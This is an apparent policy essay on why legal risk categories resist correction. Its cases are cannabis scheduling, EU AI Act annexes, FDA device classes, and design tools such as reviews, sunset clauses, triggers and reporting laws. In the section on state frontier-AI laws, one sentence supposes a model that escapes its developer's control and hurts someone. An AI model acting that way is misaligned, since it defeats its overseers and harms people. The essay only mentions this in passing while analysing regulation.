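Legislators can avoid this by naming the product in the second law instead of its category. One bill in Congress would deny the deductions to marijuana businesses by name, so moving the drug to another schedule would not change their taxes. But a law that names the product can also stay in force after the reason for it is gone. Federal minimum sentences for marijuana offences depend on the quantity of the drug, so they would stay the same if officials moved it to a lower schedule.

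AI law already has such links, since a medical device's class helps determine whether its software is high-risk. The Commission also proposed a liability law in 2022, since withdrawn, that would have helped injured people obtain evidence about systems the AI Act classes as high-risk. Under that law, removing a use from Annex III would also have weakened the position of people suing over that use.

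A third, less obvious cause is that firms that have already paid to comply may defend a category, even though keeping it doesn't get their money back. Suppose a firm spent €250,000 to make its CV-ranking tool meet the high-risk duties and spends €40,000 a year to keep it compliant. Dropping the category would save the firm €40,000 a year, but it would also let competitors enter the market without spending €250,000 first. If they would take more than €40,000 a year of the firm's profit, the firm does better by defending the category, even if it once opposed it. Some opposition therefore turns into support after companies comply, so a category is easiest to correct in the months before its duties apply.

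Some groups benefit from a category without selling the product. Certifiers and consultants earn money from it each year, and theories of capture explain why small groups like these often win against larger, scattered ones. An agency can also have a stake, as the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) does when it both enforces American drug law and decides which schedule a drug belongs in. In *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, Lawrence and Pozen (2026) propose taking scheduling decisions away from the DEA and letting more kinds of people take part in them. They would also restrict lobbying by drug manufacturers, who can profit from a schedule that is too loose. The fact that a group defends a category proves little about whether the category is wrong, since patients and rejected job applicants also defend categories when they can.

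### Cannabis and the missing research

The fifth cause is that a category can prevent the research that would correct it. Schedule I, which includes heroin, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

Congress put cannabis in Schedule I while admitting that it knew too little. In an August 1970 letter that ProCon reproduces, Roger Egeberg, a senior health department official, wrote of "a considerable void in our knowledge of the plant" and recommended keeping cannabis in Schedule I "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". The Supreme Court called this a "preliminary classification" in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), which FindLaw reprints. The plan was to codify early and then learn, but Congress set no deadline for reviewing the studies and reconsidering the classification.

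The 1970 law also created the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse to study cannabis. Its 1972 report, *Marihuana: A Signal of Misunderstanding*, recommended that possessing the drug for personal use no longer be a crime. The report rejected the beliefs that cannabis is physically addictive, causes insanity and leads to crime, according to BeyondTHC's *The Shafer Commission Report 1972*, an account sympathetic to cannabis users. An earlier report in New York had waited almost 30 years for a serious hearing. The commission's chairman, Raymond Shafer, thought his would get one sooner, but President Nixon ignored it.

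That same year, a campaign group filed the first petition to move cannabis out of Schedule I. The case lasted 22 years and produced four appeal court opinions before the DEA's refusal finally stood. In *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, Kreit (2026) explains why such petitions kept failing. Congress had not defined "accepted medical use", so the DEA wrote a five-part test, and a drug had to pass every part. One part required the kind of extremely expensive randomised trials that companies run to get a new medicine approved.

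Schedule I made those trials harder to run. Nobody could legally produce or possess the drug outside federally approved studies, and the DEA limited how much growers could produce for research each year. For about half a century, a single farm at the University of Mississippi supplied all the cannabis used in research. McKenna and Boyd write in *How a Drug's Schedule I Status Restricts Research* that researchers still report barriers to studying Schedule I drugs. Congress created a special procedure for cannabis research in 2022. When the government loosened the category in April 2026, the Justice Department said one reason was to improve research.

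But missing research only partly explains the problem. In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found substantial evidence that cannabis or its compounds help with chronic pain and with nausea from chemotherapy. This did not satisfy the DEA, and Mikos (2024) argues that the research never did. The DEA's test also required a drug's chemistry to be reproducible. The chemistry of cannabis varies from strain to strain, so no trial of the plant in general could have met that requirement.

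The change came in August 2023, when the health department stopped testing marijuana against the DEA's definitions and recommended moving it to Schedule III, which is for drugs with an accepted medical use and a lower potential for abuse. The Attorney General proposed the move in May 2024 without the DEA's agreement. Revising a category may therefore depend less on new evidence than on who decides what counts as evidence. In Vanderbilt Law's *While Marijuana Will Soon Be Rescheduled*, Mikos argues that the decision leaves in place the barriers to removing other drugs, such as psilocybin, from Schedule I.

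On 23 April 2026 the Acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, moved marijuana sold under a state medical licence, and any marijuana product that the FDA approves, into Schedule III, effective immediately. He used a power to carry out drug treaties, which let him skip the usual findings of fact. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I pending a hearing.

That hearing took place in the summer, and the only outside participants the DEA admitted were opponents of the change, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which filed the 1972 petition. On 29 September the judge paused the case to consider a GAO report on gaps in the government's procedures for scheduling drugs. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written arguments. Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November, and the judge had not yet made his recommendation,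 according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). The provisional placement has now lasted 56 years for everyone outside the medical system.

Even moving cannabis entirely to Schedule III would leave a deeper fault, which is that the boundaries of the schedules are wrong. Kreit (2021), in *Federal Marijuana Reform and the Controlled Substances Act*, points out that a drug with low potential for abuse and no medical use would fit none of the five schedules. Every schedule also bans recreational use, which 24 states now allow. Pozen and Lawrence (2026), in *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist*, argue that the available schedules push regulators towards either too much criminal law or too much commerce. Fifty years of argument over which schedule cannabis belongs in did not correct these boundaries.

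Strict classification made cannabis hard to study. AI categories are less likely to block research so directly, because the AI Act does not apply to systems that developers build solely for scientific research. The greater danger for AI is a category that is too lenient. Tenant screening, for example, may be classified so lightly that no one keeps records.

### What eight EU laws provide for

Legislators know that categories become outdated, and recent EU laws contain many clauses for updating them. One legal scholar used 14 criteria to compare eight EU laws on digital technology, all adopted between 2022 and 2024. The laws cover data sharing, large online platforms, banks' computer systems, computer chips, cybersecurity and AI. The criteria cover the process of revising a law, from whether officials must collect data on its effects to whether some body has the job of proposing changes.

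Nearly all of the eight laws require reviews, usually every three to five years, and most require officials to monitor at least some effects. Only the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives regulators a close to continuous supply of data. Only the Chips Act and the AI Act list indicators for judging how well the law works. Under all eight, only the Commission can formally start a revision.

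The AI Act does better than most of the others, especially on consultation and on bodies that learn from enforcement.

| Stage of a revision | What the AI Act has | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing a problem | Yearly reports on sandboxes and on police use of live biometric identification | Continuous data from companies, in a form computers can process |
| Deciding to act | Yearly reviews of Annex III and the bans, four-yearly reviews of most other parts | A measured level at which revision becomes compulsory |
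| Making the change | Delegated acts for annexes and some procedures | A quick way to change core definitions, such as "AI system" |
| Learning from experience | An AI Office, a board of member states and an advisory forum | A right for member states or national regulators to start a revision |

The comparison covers what the laws permit, not whether laws with more of these features get revised sooner or better. The AI Act's history suggests some caution, since the Digital Omnibus owed little to the features on which the Act scores well. Some of the gaps also matter less than they appear to. The scholar criticises the review clauses in the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act because they don't empower the Commission to propose amendments, but the EU treaties already let the Commission propose laws at any time.

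### Reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review obliges officials to examine a category on a known date. Companies lose little certainty because the category stays the same unless someone takes a further step, but this also makes reviews weak. The first yearly review of Annex III recommended no changes, though the duties had not yet taken effect, and the FDA missed Congress's 1995 deadline for its remaining exempt devices by more than 20 years.

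The comparison of the eight laws recommends strengthening reviews by requiring officials either to propose a change or to justify keeping the rule. They would review technical annexes perhaps every year, operating rules every three years and a law's core every five. Having to explain itself might embarrass an agency that has ignored clear evidence, but it would do less to correct a category like Schedule I, because the DEA always had an explanation. Reviews would be more effective if someone outside the agency also judged whether the explanation was good enough.

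An expiry date, or "sunset clause", ends a rule unless legislators renew it, so inaction removes the rule instead of preserving it. Suppose a law needs the consent of three bodies, and each independently has a 20% chance of blocking it. The law then passes 51% of the time. A wrong category with no expiry date would therefore survive about half of all attempts to remove it, but an expiry date would make a correct category lapse about half the time, because at least one body would block its renewal.

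An expiry date makes a risk category's future much less certain. A company that needs five years to earn back the cost of a conformity assessment will hesitate to pay for one if the requirement might lapse after three. Opponents of the category can also demand concessions in return for renewing it.

American drug law also uses expiry dates. In an emergency, officials can put a drug into Schedule I with less fact-finding, but the order expires after two years, or three if extended. In 2018 the DEA used this power for a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Congress repeatedly extended the order, then made the placement permanent in 2025. The expiry date forced legislators to return to the question, and the 2025 law also made research on Schedule I drugs somewhat easier, but they never let the category lapse. Renewing a strict rule is safer for politicians than letting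 it lapse and being held responsible for the next death, so expiry dates probably correct excessive strictness less often than their supporters hope.

Expiry dates seem best suited to categories that legislators adopt as a guess and could replace without much disruption. For example, a duty to keep logs for three years could lapse without making anyone's investment worthless. If Congress had set the 1970 placement of cannabis to expire after five years, it would at least have had to vote in 1975 on whether to renew the placement, with the commission's report available.

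### Delegated powers and triggers

Delegated powers let an agency change a category without a new law. The best evidence that this helps is the FDA's switch from regulations to simpler orders in 2012, after which the agency cleared most of a backlog dating from 1976. The European Commission has not yet used its powers to change the AI Act's compute threshold or the list in Annex III.

The American Attorney General has been able to move drugs between schedules since 1970, and the process usually runs smoothly. According to *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026), the GAO found that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. That figure leaves out cases that never reached a decision, which is where lock-in would show. Agreement also doesn't establish that the two agencies were right.

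How much certainty companies lose depends on the notice they get. Blanche's order took effect immediately, which suited licensed cannabis businesses because it relaxed their duties and cut their taxes. An order that tightened a category overnight would have been much harder for companies to cope with. The next Attorney General may also try to reverse Blanche's order with a new one, so a business that registers with the DEA under the new rules is taking a political risk.

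A trigger goes further than a delegated power because it obliges officials to act when an indicator reaches a set level. The proposal that accompanies the comparison of EU laws suggests several indicators, including the rate of harmful incidents, compliance costs as a share of a small firm's revenue, and a fall in the number of new companies. A trigger for the compute threshold could require the Commission to revise the threshold, or publish its reasons for not doing so, within six months of the 50th model crossing it. Companies could follow the count and anticipate a revision, so a good trigger may leave them with more certainty than a discretionary power would.

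There is little evidence that triggers work. None of the eight EU laws has a fully automatic one. The Chips Act comes closest because it requires officials to report a detailed list of measures every year, but a bad result does not oblige anyone to change the law. In the United States, a Medicare formula was supposed to cut doctors' fees automatically whenever spending grew too fast, but Congress overrode the cuts more than a dozen times and repealed the formula in 2015. Legislators can switch off a trigger when a powerful group dislikes the result, though they have to do so in public.

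Someone must also choose the indicator early, with the same poor evidence that made the category doubtful. Officials can add up some effects of a wrong category, such as incidents and compliance costs, but no register lists the companies that never started because the rules were too heavy. The proposal suggests comparing countries with different rules and asking entrepreneurs about projects they abandoned. Both would help a little, but entrepreneurs have a reason to blame regulation for projects that would have failed anyway.

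The same proposal would let member states with at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review. The Commission would no longer be the only body able to start one, and national regulators may well see problems first. But lobbyists could also press national governments to demand reviews. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so with one more medium-sized country they could force a review of any category that bothered their own companies. In 2025 both wanted a higher compute threshold for roughly that reason.

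### Reporting before sorting

Governments can also postpone setting risk categories and require companies to report first. Three American states have taken this approach to the most advanced AI models. Each state covers large developers, defined mainly by computing power and revenue, and requires them to disclose what they are doing, without ranking their models by risk.

| State law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
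| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The trade publication The Paypers explains the New York and California duties in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits, the first that any state has required, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

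Companies lose little certainty under these laws because they write their own frameworks and set their own thresholds. But they can also loosen a threshold that was right, as their revisions show. An auditor can check only whether a company followed its framework, so the company would pass even if the framework was weak.

The laws have produced little public evidence so far. Two of the three are not yet in force. In California, companies send incident reports to the state's emergency services office, and the reports are exempt from the public records law. The office does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027, when the yearly recommendations on the law's definitions also begin. That year will be the first test of whether reports lead to revision.

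Reporting laws still rely on categories, because legislators have to define what companies must report. California's "critical safety incidents" are mostly events involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. That definition covers a model that escapes its developer's control and hurts someone. It probably excludes many near misses, and it doesn't cover a hiring tool that ranks good applicants last. If the worst dangers turn out to fall outside the definition, the reports could look reassuring for years.

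Medicine's record is more encouraging. Without reports of complications, the FDA would have had little reason to begin its slow correction of surgical mesh's risk category.

### Making rules harder to loosen

The main objection to all these designs is that people can rely less on a law that is easy to revise. Companies may build for one set of duties and then face another. Whoever can correct a category can also weaken it, even when the evidence supports the category.

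The comparison's answer to the first point is that legal certainty does not require rules to stay the same. If a law sets out when officials will review it, what evidence they will use and how they will make changes, companies can predict the process. That helps a firm decide whether to hire a compliance officer. It helps less if the firm is designing a product that will go on sale in three years, because the firm needs to know what its duties will be. Colorado's lawmakers followed legal procedure each time they changed the state's AI law, but companies that had prepared early still lost the money they had spent.

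Legislators can make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. They might let an agency add a product to a strict category by order but require a new law to remove one. They could also require published evidence and an outside review before any duty is relaxed, or delay the change for a year to give opponents time to respond. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since the Commission can remove a use from Annex III only if overall protection does not fall.

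The size of the difference should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly loosening a rule does four times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, officials should loosen it once they are more than 80% sure that doing so is safe. If the harm is 19 times as great, as it might be for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they should wait until they are 95% sure. If the two mistakes do about the same harm, 50% is enough. Applying a single strict test to every product will therefore be right for some products but much too demanding for others.

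Cannabis is the best argument against making a risk category easier to tighten than to loosen. American law lets officials put a drug into Schedule I quickly on limited evidence, but the DEA's test made it extremely hard to get one out, partly because Schedule I status itself made the required evidence hard to gather. Excessive strictness also tends to harm people who cannot show the harm, such as patients who never received a treatment or small firms that could not afford to enter the market.

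Making categories easier to tighten than to loosen can even discourage protection. If officials know that a use will be nearly impossible to remove from Annex III, they may hesitate to add it while the evidence is incomplete. The asymmetry also raises the stakes of lobbying over the first draft. Many revisions are neither looser nor stricter overall. When the FDA split surgical mesh into two classes, or the EU rewrote "safety component", some products gained or lost duties and others kept the same ones. If a law had separate procedures for tightening and loosening, someone would first have to decide which applied to each revision, and companies would present loosening as mere clarification.

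Some of these problems have practical remedies. A company whose product is in a strict category could have the right to a decision within a fixed time if it brings evidence, as makers of new medical devices do under the FDA's De Novo route. Researchers could have access to the product whatever its category, so that strict rules don't limit what anyone can learn about it. And officials could loosen a category's rules only for the uses with the best evidence, as Blanche did for medical cannabis.

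If legislators make it easier to tighten companies' duties than to loosen them, they should also give companies longer to adapt to tightening, except where the harm is too serious to wait. A company whose duties suddenly become heavier may be breaking the law, while one whose duties become lighter has rarely lost much beyond what it has already spent. For example, a regulator could add tenant screening to the high-risk tier by order, require logs within three months and allow 18 months for the full assessment.
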